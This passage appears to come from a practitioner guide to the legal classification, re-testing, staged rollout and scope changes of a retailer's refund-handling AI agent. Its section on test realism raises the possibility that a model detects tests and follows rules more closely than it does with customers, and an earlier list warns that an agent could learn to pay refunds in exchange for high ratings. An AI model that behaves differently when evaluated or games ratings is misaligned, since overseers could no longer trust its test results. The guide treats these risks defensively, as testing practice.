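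Putting an existing agent to a new use can be a large change legally. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify common agents by their actions. Under their classification, a customer service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds triggers transparency duties and data protection law, but it becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into credit decisions.

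If the retailer bought the agent from a supplier, it has been a deployer until now. Under Article 25(1)(c), it takes over the duties of a provider, including the conformity assessment, because it changed the purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that made it high-risk. If the retailer built the agent itself, it was already the provider, but the system it provides is now high-risk.

The supplier normally has to give the new provider information and technical access. According to CERRE, that duty does not apply if the supplier clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer should therefore read its contract before planning the feature, because it could take on a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them.

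A disclaimer is unlikely to keep the agent out of the high-risk category. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an exclusion in the terms of service is insufficient under the draft guidelines if the provider's own examples promote the excluded use. By the same logic, the retailer can't avoid the category by writing "this agent does not assess credit" while the agent accepts and rejects applicants.

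Some ways of offering instalments carry less risk:

| Design | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The agent explains the terms and passes the application to the payment company | The agent stays a support agent; the payment company answers for its own scoring system |
| Ordinary software offers instalments on every order under $200 | Nobody is assessing the customer, so the high-risk category probably doesn't apply |
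| The agent summarises the customer's history and an employee decides | Unclear, because the summary may shape the decision |
| The agent accepts or rejects the customer | Probably high-risk |

Summarizing someone's payment record resembles a case that CERRE considers unsettled, in which HR staff use a general assistant to compare CVs but rank the candidates themselves. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but not those that profile people, and the summary could well count as profiling.

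An agent might also start assessing credit without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a customer asks to pay next month, and the agent checks their past orders, judges them reliable and promises instalments. CERRE notes that Article 25(1)(c) fits such cases badly because it assumes that somebody chose the new purpose, and asks regulators to clarify who would be responsible. The retailer can avoid the question by giving the agent no tool that can grant credit and listing instalment decisions as an excluded task.

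### Which dates apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

High-risk systems already in service on the relevant date are exempt from the new requirements until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the retailer's agent starts deciding on instalments in October 2027, it stays exempt as long as its design stays the same. The retailer may lose the exemption if it replaces the model in February 2028.

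Starting in January 2028 would probably be too late, even though the support agent has been running since March 2026. The exemption covers high-risk systems that were in service before the cutoff date, and the agent was not high-risk then.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the exemption as ending when a system is "substantially modified". The regulation refers instead to a significant change in design, and the difference could matter. A change of purpose alone can be a substantial modification, but it may not be a significant change in design, which suggests that somebody altered the system itself. A planned model replacement might be a significant design change without being a substantial modification. A company that relies on the exemption should check each change against both phrases.

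### Whether untraceable drift keeps an agent off the market

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift can't be traced "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". If they are right, a provider couldn't lawfully put such an agent on the EU market once the requirements apply.

The definition of substantial modification supports this view. Suppose the instalment agent keeps notes on past customers and approves 62% of applicants in January but 55% in June. The retailer can't tell whether the notes, the supplier's model or the applicants have changed. Article 43(4) exempts learned changes only if the provider planned for them, and the retailer can't show that this change falls within its plan or that its first assessment still describes the agent.

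However, the conclusion has no immediate effect on the market, because the high-risk requirements have been postponed. They were due in August when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, but an agent that assesses credit now doesn't have to meet them until December 2027. An agent already in service by then might drift for years and stay exempt, if regulators decide that changes in its stored notes don't count as changes in its design.

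After that date, much depends on what "untraceable" means. On CERRE's reading, learned changes are acceptable if the provider anticipated them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. A provider may be able to check that a change stays within those limits without knowing its cause. For example, the retailer could give the agent the same 500 invented applications every month. If the agent's decisions on them stay within the agreed limits, the fall from 62% to 55% is probably due to a change in the applicants. If the agent now rejects many applications it approved in January, the retailer knows the agent has changed and can suspend it before finding out why.

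Drift might therefore be lawful if the provider has measured its effect, even if the cause is unknown. If the provider can't measure the drift, it would be unlawful on both readings, because nobody could show that the agent was still accurate enough. Nannini and colleagues are right about this narrower set of cases.

The 2026 amendment also lists agentic AI among the technologies that independent assessment bodies can apply to assess, which suggests that lawmakers expect some agents to pass. Nannini and colleagues object to untraceable drift rather than to agents as such, so the amendment doesn't contradict them. But the evidence an agent will need is still uncertain, partly because the technical standards were only drafts when Nannini and colleagues wrote.

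The retailer can avoid most of the problem by making drift easier to trace. If the agent keeps no notes between customers, runs on a fixed model version and takes its rules from numbered files, an unexplained change in its behavior has few possible sources. The agent then can't learn from experience, which is a reasonable trade-off for decisions about credit.

### US banking guidance

Banks have had to manage changing models for much longer than retailers. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had used since 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

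Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a new use is a source of risk even if the model hasn't changed. A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider analysing the new use and its limitations further, and review whether its existing controls are enough. For instance, a bank that built a model to predict missed credit card payments should do this before using it to approve instalments for first-time shoppers. The retailer's rule puts a new use at level 3 for the same reason.

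The regulators say that how often a bank validates a model should depend on factors such as the model's purpose and how much and how often it changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need may justify using it sooner if the bank limits its use or monitors it more closely. A retailer could take the same approach when its supplier retires a model at two weeks' notice and full re-validation of the replacement takes four weeks. In the meantime, the new model can prepare refunds for staff to approve.

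However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these systems are new and changing quickly. In a single loan application, the guidance could cover the conventional statistical model that calculates the credit score but not the agent that collects the applicant's details, requests the score and explains the result. An error by the agent, such as entering a monthly income as a yearly one, can make the score useless even if the model is well validated.

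The regulators tell banks to rely on their own risk management to choose suitable controls for excluded systems. Neither the footnote nor the cover letter mentions a request for public information about agents or gives a date for further guidance. A bank can still use the guidance's principles, but it can't cite the guidance as evidence that its agent has been through an accepted process.

### Approving changes in advance

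US law lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved before they make them. The device regulator, the FDA, calls the document describing these changes a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for devices that use AI in December 2024, explained it in a January 2025 webinar, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, and updated it in August 2025.

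A plan is optional and has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how well the modified device should perform. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, with a measure of success for each. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of every change, alone and together, and how the protocol reduces the risks.

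Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker documents a change and releases it without another FDA review if the description includes the change and the maker followed the protocol and reached the required performance. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and in most cases the maker has to make a new submission.

The plan therefore removes a second approval but keeps the tests. The retailer could use one for level 3 changes that it expects to make repeatedly. Its heads of finance and returns would approve the plan once, and the support manager could then release any change that met its terms. A first version might look like this, with hypothetical limits:

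| Planned change | Protocol | Impact and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A longer return window for one product category, up to 60 days | Replay last week's return decisions under both windows and test the days around the new limit. Release only if every difference is an intended one. | Refunds will rise. The weekly ceiling stays at $90,000. |
| New wording about the agent's tone | Run 300 late returns in which customers plead for an exception. Release if the agent wrongly pays at most six. | The agent may become too generous or too cold. Staff read 50 extra conversations in the first week. |
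| A minor update to the same supplier's model | Repeat all launch tests, then use the update for 5% of conversations for four weeks. Release if it meets the launch standards in both. | Any task may get worse. Staff approve all refunds during the trial. |

The pass mark for tone separates good versions from bad ones fairly well. An agent that wrongly pays 1% of such requests would pass the test about 97% of the time, while one that wrongly pays 5% would pass less than 1% of the time. The plan sets the mark before the test, so nobody can lower it after a disappointing result.

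The changes may also interact. A longer window and a warmer tone might each pass alone, but together increase refunds by leading customers to expect exceptions. The retailer should introduce planned changes one at a time, two weeks apart.

The support manager can't use the plan if the retailer wants a 90-day window, which the description doesn't include, or if a new tone fails the protocol by leading to nine wrong payments in 300. The three-level rule then applies as usual.

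Several kinds of change don't fit any such plan:

- A new purpose, such as deciding on instalments. The retailer has no test cases for credit decisions and hasn't settled what a good decision would be, so it can't write a meaningful pass mark.
- A change that someone else makes without notice, such as a redefined date field or a silent model update. The plan can require a test only if the retailer knows there is something to test.
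- A shift in what customers ask for. The retailer can decide beforehand when to start a review, but it can't approve the agent's handling of requests nobody has seen yet.
- Open-ended learning. "The agent will improve from customer feedback" doesn't specify a modification, and the agent might learn to pay refunds in exchange for high ratings. A plan could allow one narrow kind of note, such as which couriers are running late.
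- An emergency, such as a product recall, where the retailer has to act before it can finish a four-week trial.

A plan also depends on the agent it was written for. The FDA ties each plan to the version of the device it authorised, so a maker that significantly changes the device outside the plan has to establish the plan again. If the retailer moves to another company's model, the old pass marks may no longer cover the relevant mistakes. The heads of finance and returns should then suspend the plan until the new agent has passed a full re-validation and they have approved the plan again.

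## Re-testing an agent after a change or a model replacement

Suppose the supplier of the retailer's model announces on 1 September 2026 that it will shut the model down on 31 October. Under the three-level rule, a new model requires re-validation of the whole agent, which the retailer can carry out in six steps:

1. Freeze the candidate, which is the new version it intends to release.
2. Run affected and protected tasks several times on the old version and the candidate.
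3. Inspect every task that got worse.
4. Run the candidate beside the old version on real conversations, without letting it act.
5. Release it to a small share of customers, then to more.
6. Keep a rollback ready throughout.

### Freezing the candidate and choosing the tests

The retailer records the candidate's model version, instructions, tool definitions, database format and help articles, and gives the candidate an empty memory. Nobody may edit any of these until the tests end, because any results from before an edit would be for a different version of the agent.

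If the grader is a language model, it has to stay the same too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept the grading instructions fixed and changed only the model that judged whether a passage answered a search query. Newer versions did not consistently grade better. In one test, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human grades from 56% to 36%.

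Replacing the model isn't meant to change the shop's decisions, so every task the old version got right is a protected task. The tests should include the 1,050 launch cases and every case the retailer has added since, such as returns before and after day 14 and warranty claims on refurbished phones.

Past incidents make good tests if the retailer can reproduce them. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records each point in a run where the outcome could vary, such as a model's reply or a tool's result. The software can then replay some of those points and run the others live. In a trial with six recorded failures and a simulated model, the resulting tests failed on faulty code and passed on repaired code every time. The retailer could replay the database results from the day its agent paid a late refund and let the new model make the decision. This works only while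 the new model makes the same calls as the old one. If it looks up something else, it needs a test copy of the database.

The tests should check decisions, not exact wording. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends methods that check relations between results. For example, rewording a request must not change the decision, and moving a purchase to an earlier date must never turn a refusal into a refund. Rewording deserves particular attention because many models still have trouble with it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that most handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many had trouble when the same instruction was worded differently.

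### Why one run is not enough

Suppose the agent passes a certain task 90% of the time. If the retailer changes nothing and runs the task twice, the two results differ with probability:

2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18

In half of those cases, the second result is worse. Across 100 such tasks, an unchanged agent would appear to have about nine regressions.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between repeated runs, using 60,000 runs of coding agents. They ran each agent ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, and the share it solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words, did not help. In one pair of runs at zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search"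 in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

Averaging several runs reduces the problem. With the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change requires two runs of each version. A two-point change requires nine runs of each, and a one-point change requires 36.

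Detecting a change in a single task takes many more runs, because each run gives only a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in one scenario takes about 100 runs. That is about right if the retailer already knows that the old version passes 90% of the time. If it has to estimate that rate from new runs, it needs about 215 runs of each version. Testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at the paper's assumed price of $5 to $15 a run. But the paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each, so an operator should price a few runs of its own agent before deciding that repeated testing is too expensive.

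Bhardwaj also adds a third verdict, "inconclusive," to pass and fail. It means there are too few runs to tell a real drop from chance, so the tester needs more before deciding.

The retailer can save money by testing in two rounds. It runs every case three times on each version, then runs the cases that got worse another 20 times on each version. It should judge those cases only on the 20 new runs, because the early results that led it to pick them may have been bad luck. If the old version passes all 20 and the candidate passes 13, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.4% of the time. If the old version passes 18 and the candidate passes 16, the result is inconclusive.

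Running a case three times may not reveal a moderate decline. If its pass rate falls from 100% to 80%, all three runs will still pass about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). But if the pass rates of ten similar late-return cases fall by the same amount, the chance that all 30 runs pass is about 0.1%. The retailer should therefore count failures by type of request as well as by case.

For forbidden payments, an average matters less than an upper limit. If n independent tests produce no failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies:

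(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The limit is about 1% for the 300 launch tests on returns, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. Running 30 cases ten times each does not count as 300 independent tests, because the agent may pass those cases every time and still fail on a kind of request they don't cover.

Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is. One of the coding agents solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts, but only 16% all five times. A customer who asks for a refund gets one attempt, so the retailer should care about the lowest figure. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency remained low even in recent models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A more capable replacement may therefore treat identical customers less consistently than the old model did.

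### What a steady average can hide

Suppose the retailer's candidate gets these results on the launch tests:

| Type of request | Old version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 392 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Returns within the rules | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Late returns | 148 of 150 | 136 of 150 |
| Excluded tasks | 194 of 200 | 198 of 200 |
| Total | 1,034 of 1,050 | 1,034 of 1,050 |

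Both versions score 98.5% because the candidate fixed 12 cases and broke 12 others. But all the broken cases are late returns, where a mistake costs money. If chance alone had changed those 12 results, all 12 would have worsened only about once in 4,000 times (0.5^12).

Replacing a model can raise the average score while lowering the pass rate on some questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each, from three public tests of specialist knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They counted a change as reliable if it was statistically significant and moved a question's pass rate by at least 20 points. They compared each pair of models on each test, and all nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six comparisons where the average rose, the pass rate fell reliably on between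 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions.

They also picked one answer per question at random to see what a single run would have shown. Across the nine comparisons, only 87 of the 202 reliable losses showed up as a right answer turning wrong. Another 88 answers turned wrong on questions with no reliable loss. A team that relied on single runs would have missed more than half of the reliable losses, and about half of the losses it did see would have been doubtful.

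Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models still made mistakes, and none of the questions involved tools or customers. Their percentages therefore don't predict what a shop would see, though nothing suggests that support work is exempt from the pattern.

Some of the losses were only in format. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but just 0.04 points below when the marking ignored small differences in format. A customer wouldn't notice such differences in an email, but they might cause an error in the software that reads the order number from a handover note, so the retailer should mark those notes strictly.

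Staff should read the log of every confirmed regression, partly because the test itself may be wrong. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a widely used customer service benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. At the retailer, an old test case might still expect a 30-day window for headphones bought in July.

### Pass marks for each kind of risk

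Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that a company set a separate pass mark for each kind of risk and block any update that misses one. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, while every output must have the right format and none may break a security rule. The retailer's marks might look like this:

| Risk | Test | Release only if |
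|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refunds | 600 different requests, one run each | The candidate proposes none |
| Requests outside the scope | 200 requests, five runs each | No type of request has a confirmed regression |
| Wrong answers about orders | 400 questions, three runs each | The average falls by less than one point |
| Unreadable handover notes | Every handover in the tests | Software can read all of them |

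If a candidate meets the first pass mark, its plausible rate of forbidden refunds is at most about 0.5%. The mark is strict, because a candidate that averages one forbidden refund per 1,000 requests would fail it 45% of the time. The retailer could allow an exception for cases where the refund check outside the model would have blocked the payment, but it should write that exception down before testing starts so that nobody adds it later to pass a candidate that failed.

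Chishti and colleagues tried their method on 25 coding prompts with several Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Structured output changed most between versions, while login code was stable. One database function passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day, which they took as a sign that the supplier had silently changed something. That is too few runs to establish a change, since an unchanged model can also pass a test one day and fail it the next. They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet has a sound way to judge whether a set of prompts covers enough.

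### Running the candidate beside the old version

Tests contain only the requests that somebody thought of, so the next step is to run the candidate on real conversations while the old version continues to serve customers. Software gives the candidate each conversation up to the point of a decision, records what it would do, and blocks any payment or email it attempts. Each decision has to be tested separately because, once the two versions reply differently, the customer's next message responds to the old version rather than the candidate.

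Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 60 of a week's 1,500 refund decisions. To estimate how much of that is chance, the retailer can run the old version on the same requests again and compare the results with its earlier decisions. If 45 decisions differ, 60 disagreements between the two versions is not alarming. Staff should still read all 60 cases, without knowing which version made which decision, because they may favour the version they are used to. At five minutes each, this takes five hours.

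Agreement between the two versions can be misleading, because both may wrongly refuse the same warranty claims. The candidate also reads the old version's replies as if they were its own, and the investment tests suggested that agents tend to continue the behaviour they find in their context. A candidate that would have given in to a pleading customer on the fifth message may refuse on the twentieth only because the old version has already declined four times.

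### Releasing it gradually, with a way back

The retailer can learn how customers respond to the candidate's own replies only by releasing it live. It should assign each customer to a version at random and keep them on it, so that someone who writes again the next day gets the same agent. Because both versions run during the same weeks, a sale or a holiday affects them equally. A conversation should finish on the version that started it, since a model that takes over can inherit the earlier one's drift.

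| Share of customers | Duration | Conversations so far | Failures that would probably have appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 weeks | 2,000 | 1 in 670 or more common |
| 20% | 1 week | 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 or more common |
| 50% | 1 week | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 or more common |

The last column uses the 3/n rule, so "probably" means a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Its figures apply only to failures that software can detect in every conversation, such as a refund outside the rules. If staff have to read conversations to find the failure, and they read one in ten, the first stage would probably reveal only failures that affect at least 1 in 67 conversations.

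At 5%, a fault that would cost $5,000 a week at full release costs about $250 a week.

The retailer should practise rolling back to the old version before the candidate serves any customers. The rollback should restore the old model, instructions and tool settings but keep the current table of return windows. The old version should not read the candidate's notes, because they may record the decisions that the rollback is meant to avoid. The retailer also has to decide what will trigger a rollback, such as a forbidden refund that gets past the checks or a sudden fall in handovers, and who may order one at night.

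In this case, the retailer can return to the old model only until 31 October, when the supplier switches it off. After that, the retailer needs a second model that it has already tested to fall back on, or staff will have to take every conversation. At six minutes each, 10,000 conversations a week would take 1,000 hours, or 25 full-time jobs.

### When a supplier retires a model

Most teams seem to replace a retired model only after it has shut down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved applications away from models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The search matched 3,933 changes involving models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample, and Kim used their judgements to correct the totals, estimating that 82% of genuine migrations came after the shutdown date.

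A late migration doesn't always mean the product broke. The checkers classed 40% of the late migrations as repairs and 45% as planned changes with no breakage mentioned, and most of the rest only tidied up lists of models. In about 8% of genuine migrations, a failure had gone unnoticed because the application hid the error, for instance by showing an apology or an empty result. One program for identifying breeds had answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The retailer could have the same problem if its software tells every customer that someone will be in touch when the model is no longer available.

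Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages, the notes programmers attach to a change, mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite. This probably understates how many teams tested, because programmers can run tests without saying so, and 11% of the changes added a line of code that checks or evaluates something. The matches also include irrelevant changes, since the checkers accepted only 62% of their sample as genuine migrations. Even allowing for these problems, many teams seem to have changed the model's name without testing the result.

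Projects tended to migrate earlier when they had longer notice. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of migrations were late. For OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building agents that had a year's notice, 13% were late, though leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged planning. Experience made no visible difference. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards.

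In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Tursio, moved its prompts from GPT-4-32k to newer models. Tursio's software turns business questions into database searches. The prompts passed all of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% of them on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models followed instructions more literally and inferred less. When asked about "the last three months", for example, GPT-4.1 left out the step that sorts results by date. The team rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, which lengthened some from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months. Tursio can now complete one in a couple of weeks, using a fixed procedure and a set of 110 questions drawn from customers' real use.

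*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Verint, which makes customer service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly by finding answers for human support staff. The team first dropped models that failed the company's vetting or couldn't produce the required format, then those that weren't clearly more accurate than the old one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave better answers but took too long. The team chose two replacements because no single model met every need. They tried five rewritten prompts on one of them, but none was clearly better than the original on both sets of test questions.

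The prompts may explain the difference. Tursio had relied on the old model to fill in what its short instructions left out, while Verint had already instructed the model to answer strictly from the sources provided. If so, the retailer can best prepare by stating its rules in full now. For example, "Decline refunds after day 30 and offer a person" should work more reliably after a model change than "be sensible about late returns".

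Casey and colleagues also checked their graders against people. On the company's own questions, the best grader accepted 90% of the right answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. A standard grading tool accepted 69% of the wrong ones. These rates come from a small sample, with only 14 wrong answers for the best grader, but errors of this size would matter a great deal. Let t be the share of right answers that a grader accepts, f the share of wrong answers it accepts, and s the score it gives. The true share of right answers is then:

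c = (s − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the retailer's grader has t = 0.9 and f = 0.4, and scores the old version at 80% and the candidate at 75%. The true figures are 80% and 70%, so the real decline is 10 percentage points, twice the decline in the grader's scores. Casey and colleagues used a more elaborate Bayesian method that also accounts for uncertainty in t and f.

### Staying on a fixed version or moving early

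A fixed model version keeps the baseline valid and spares the retailer a round of testing each time the supplier releases a new one. However, the behaviour of a fixed version can still change. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic described three faults in its own systems that affected Claude Sonnet 4, including one that misrouted up to 16% of requests. The retailer should therefore rerun a small set of tests every week, even if it changes nothing.

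The stronger objection to waiting is that it leaves too little time. A week of tests, a week of running alongside the old version and six weeks of gradual release take 56 of the 60 days between the supplier's announcement and the shutdown. Missing a single pass mark would use up the other four. The retailer would also finish just before its Christmas season, with no old model to return to.

Moving early avoids this, because the old model is still available if the new one performs poorly. But Tursio moved too early, from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.5-preview, and the supplier soon announced that it would withdraw the preview in three months. According to Kim, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for a preview, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days for its public models.

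The retailer should keep its customers on a fixed version, but test each generally available successor soon after release and switch while the old model will still be available for several months. The retailer has calculated that each full round of launch tests takes $2,625 of staff time, so four rounds a year would cost about $10,500. One week with no agent would cost about $30,000 at the same wage. The case for waiting is stronger if the agent only drafts replies for staff, because they can catch a bad model's mistakes until the tests are finished.

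### How tests lose their value

Tests can become outdated as customers' problems change. The launch tests contain no refurbished phones, although 240 customers a week now write about faulty ones. An agent could keep its perfect score on returns while the share of customers it serves properly falls. Researchers have paid this problem little attention. The review by Mirto and colleagues includes 14 papers on whether validity lasts, the fewest in any of its five areas. One person screened the papers, and half of the records that appeared in only one database came from the same engineering database, so the count is a rough guide to how much attention the problem has received. Four-fifths of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the field may not have had time to study what happens to an agent after two years.

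Mirto and colleagues conclude that operators should update their evidence after deployment. The retailer could add 50 recent conversations, with names removed, to its tests each quarter. It should score the old and new cases separately, because otherwise harder new cases will make the agent's performance appear to have declined.

**Test cases leak into the prompt.** Tursio ran the tests, rewrote the prompts that failed and repeated this until everything passed. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but because the team shaped the prompts to fit the tests, the final 100% pass rate is weak evidence of how the agent will handle other questions. In the worst case, someone pastes a failed test into the instructions as an example, and the agent passes by copying the answer. The retailer should hide about 300 cases from the people who write the instructions and use them only for the final decision.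 If a candidate fails and staff study those cases to repair it, the next candidate needs a new hidden set.

**Simulated customers are too cooperative.** Testers often have a language model play the customer because testing with people is slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that agents completed 63.6% of customer service tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all their information at the start, tolerated the agent's mistakes and never really lost their temper. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies that also found simulated users to be predictable and well organised.

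Simulated customers who volunteer details can skew a comparison even when the old and new versions face the same ones. The new version might ask fewer questions, which looks efficient when the simulated customer has already given the order number. But when a real customer writes "it's broken, sort it out", the new version may refund the wrong item. The retailer can start its tests with real first messages, instruct the simulated customer to withhold facts until the agent asks, and have staff play the most difficult customers.

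**Models may detect tests.** A model that detects a test may follow the rules more closely than it would with a customer. Test cases often contain clues, such as a customer called Test User, an order numbered 12345 or a purchase exactly 31 days old. To check for these, the retailer can mix 100 test conversations with 100 real ones and ask the candidate to identify the tests. If it sorts many more than half correctly, the tests need more realistic details. The retailer should also compare test results with the first weeks of live use. Suppose the candidate declines 99% of late refunds in tests but only 93% of similar requests from customers. It may have detected the tests, or the customers may have been more persuasive, but either way the retailer should base its decision on the 93%.

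## Widening, narrowing or withdrawing an agent's scope

Tests can show whether an agent is fit for a task, but somebody still has to decide which tasks it should have. The retailer faces that decision when monitoring confirms drift, or when customers keep asking for something the agent hands over. It has five choices:

| Decision | Evidence needed | Who decides | Cases in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
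| Repair within the present scope | A known cause, and a fix that passes the affected and protected tasks | The owner of the affected rule | Pause the affected cases until the fix is live |
| Narrow the scope | Faults confined to tasks that staff can list, while the other tasks still pass | Any rule owner, or the manager on duty | Hand over open cases of the kind removed |
| Split the work between agents | Groups of tasks that need different tools, and agents that pass tests together as well as apart | Heads of finance and returns | Finish on the old agent; send new cases to the new ones |
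| Widen the scope | Tests on the new task, then a live trial | Heads of finance and returns | Finish under the old limit |
| Withdraw the agent | An unexplained fault that could do serious harm, or costs above the savings | The manager on duty can suspend it; both heads decide whether to end it | Staff take every case |

The refurbished phones could lead to any of the first four responses. If the agent mistakes warranty claims for late returns, the retailer can first try to repair the instructions so that the agent recognises these claims. If that fails, software can use the product category already listed in the order database to send every conversation about a refurbished phone to staff. The retailer could also split off a second agent that collects photographs and fault descriptions but has no access to payments. Letting the agent settle the claims would widen its scope and require tests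 that nobody has written yet.

Narrowing an agent's scope should be easier than widening it. One manager should be able to do it alone at night, and the retailer can estimate the cost of narrowing it by mistake. The agent finishes about 1,000 conversations a day without help. Suspending it for a day would leave all of them to staff, which would cost $3,000 at six minutes each and $30 an hour. Having staff handle only the refunds, about 214 a day, would cost about $640. A fault that loses $5,000 a week costs about $700 a day, so it justifies returning refunds to staff but not suspending the whole agent. If the agent were showing customers each other's addresses, the retailer should suspend it whatever the staff time costs.

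In an ordinary release, each open conversation finishes on the version of the agent that started it. But when the retailer narrows the scope because of a fault, it should move the affected conversations to staff at once, starting with those in which the agent has promised a refund but not yet paid it.

### Raising the refund limit to $500

Suppose the agent hands over 3,000 conversations a week, and 300 of them are about returns within 30 days on orders of $100 to $500. The average refund is $220. Each handover costs the retailer $6, so these 300 cost $1,800 a week. The support manager wants the agent to pay these refunds itself.

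Under DiSorbo and Ju's rule, the agent should act only if its chance of being right is above 97.3% (1 − 6/220), compared with 90% for a $60 refund. The agent's good record on small refunds is weak evidence that it can meet the higher standard, because expensive goods raise new questions, such as whether the customer returned the laptop they bought or an older one, and dishonest customers have more to gain.

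The change loosens a limit, so the agent first has to pass a full re-validation, with added cases such as a $501 refund and a $600 refund split in two. It then moves through three steps:

| Step | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | Prepare each refund for an employee to approve | At most 5 of 600 suggestions are wrong, allowing for errors that reviewers miss | More than 5 are wrong: return to handovers |
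| Capped trial | Pay a random half of eligible requests, up to $40,000 a week | At most 6 of 1,200 refunds are wrong | A seventh wrong refund, or any payment outside the amount or time rule: return to suggestions |
| Independent action | Pay all eligible requests, up to $80,000 a week | None | At least 6 of the last 200 refunds reviewed are wrong, or any payment breaks the amount or time rule: return to suggestions |

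The suggestions take two weeks. Five errors in 600 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%, at the 95% level, which is still below the 2.7% at which wrong refunds would cancel the savings. To find out how many errors the reviewers miss, the retailer plants 40 wrong suggestions and calculates:

estimated errors = errors found / share of planted errors caught

If reviewers find four real errors and catch 36 of the 40 planted ones, the estimated number of real errors is 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4, and the agent passes. If they catch only 20 of the planted errors, the estimate is 4/0.5 = 8, and the agent fails. In that case the reviewers need as much attention as the agent, because they missed half of the planted errors.

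The trial takes eight weeks, and staff check every payment the next working day. If they found six errors in 1,200 payments, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. An agent with a true error rate of 0.3% would pass about 93% of the time, so the condition is strict but not unreasonable.

Once the agent acts independently, staff review 50 of these refunds a week, so the last 200 reviewed cover four weeks. The chance of finding at least six errors in 200 reviewed refunds is under 2% if the agent gets 1% of them wrong, and about 94% if it gets 5% wrong.

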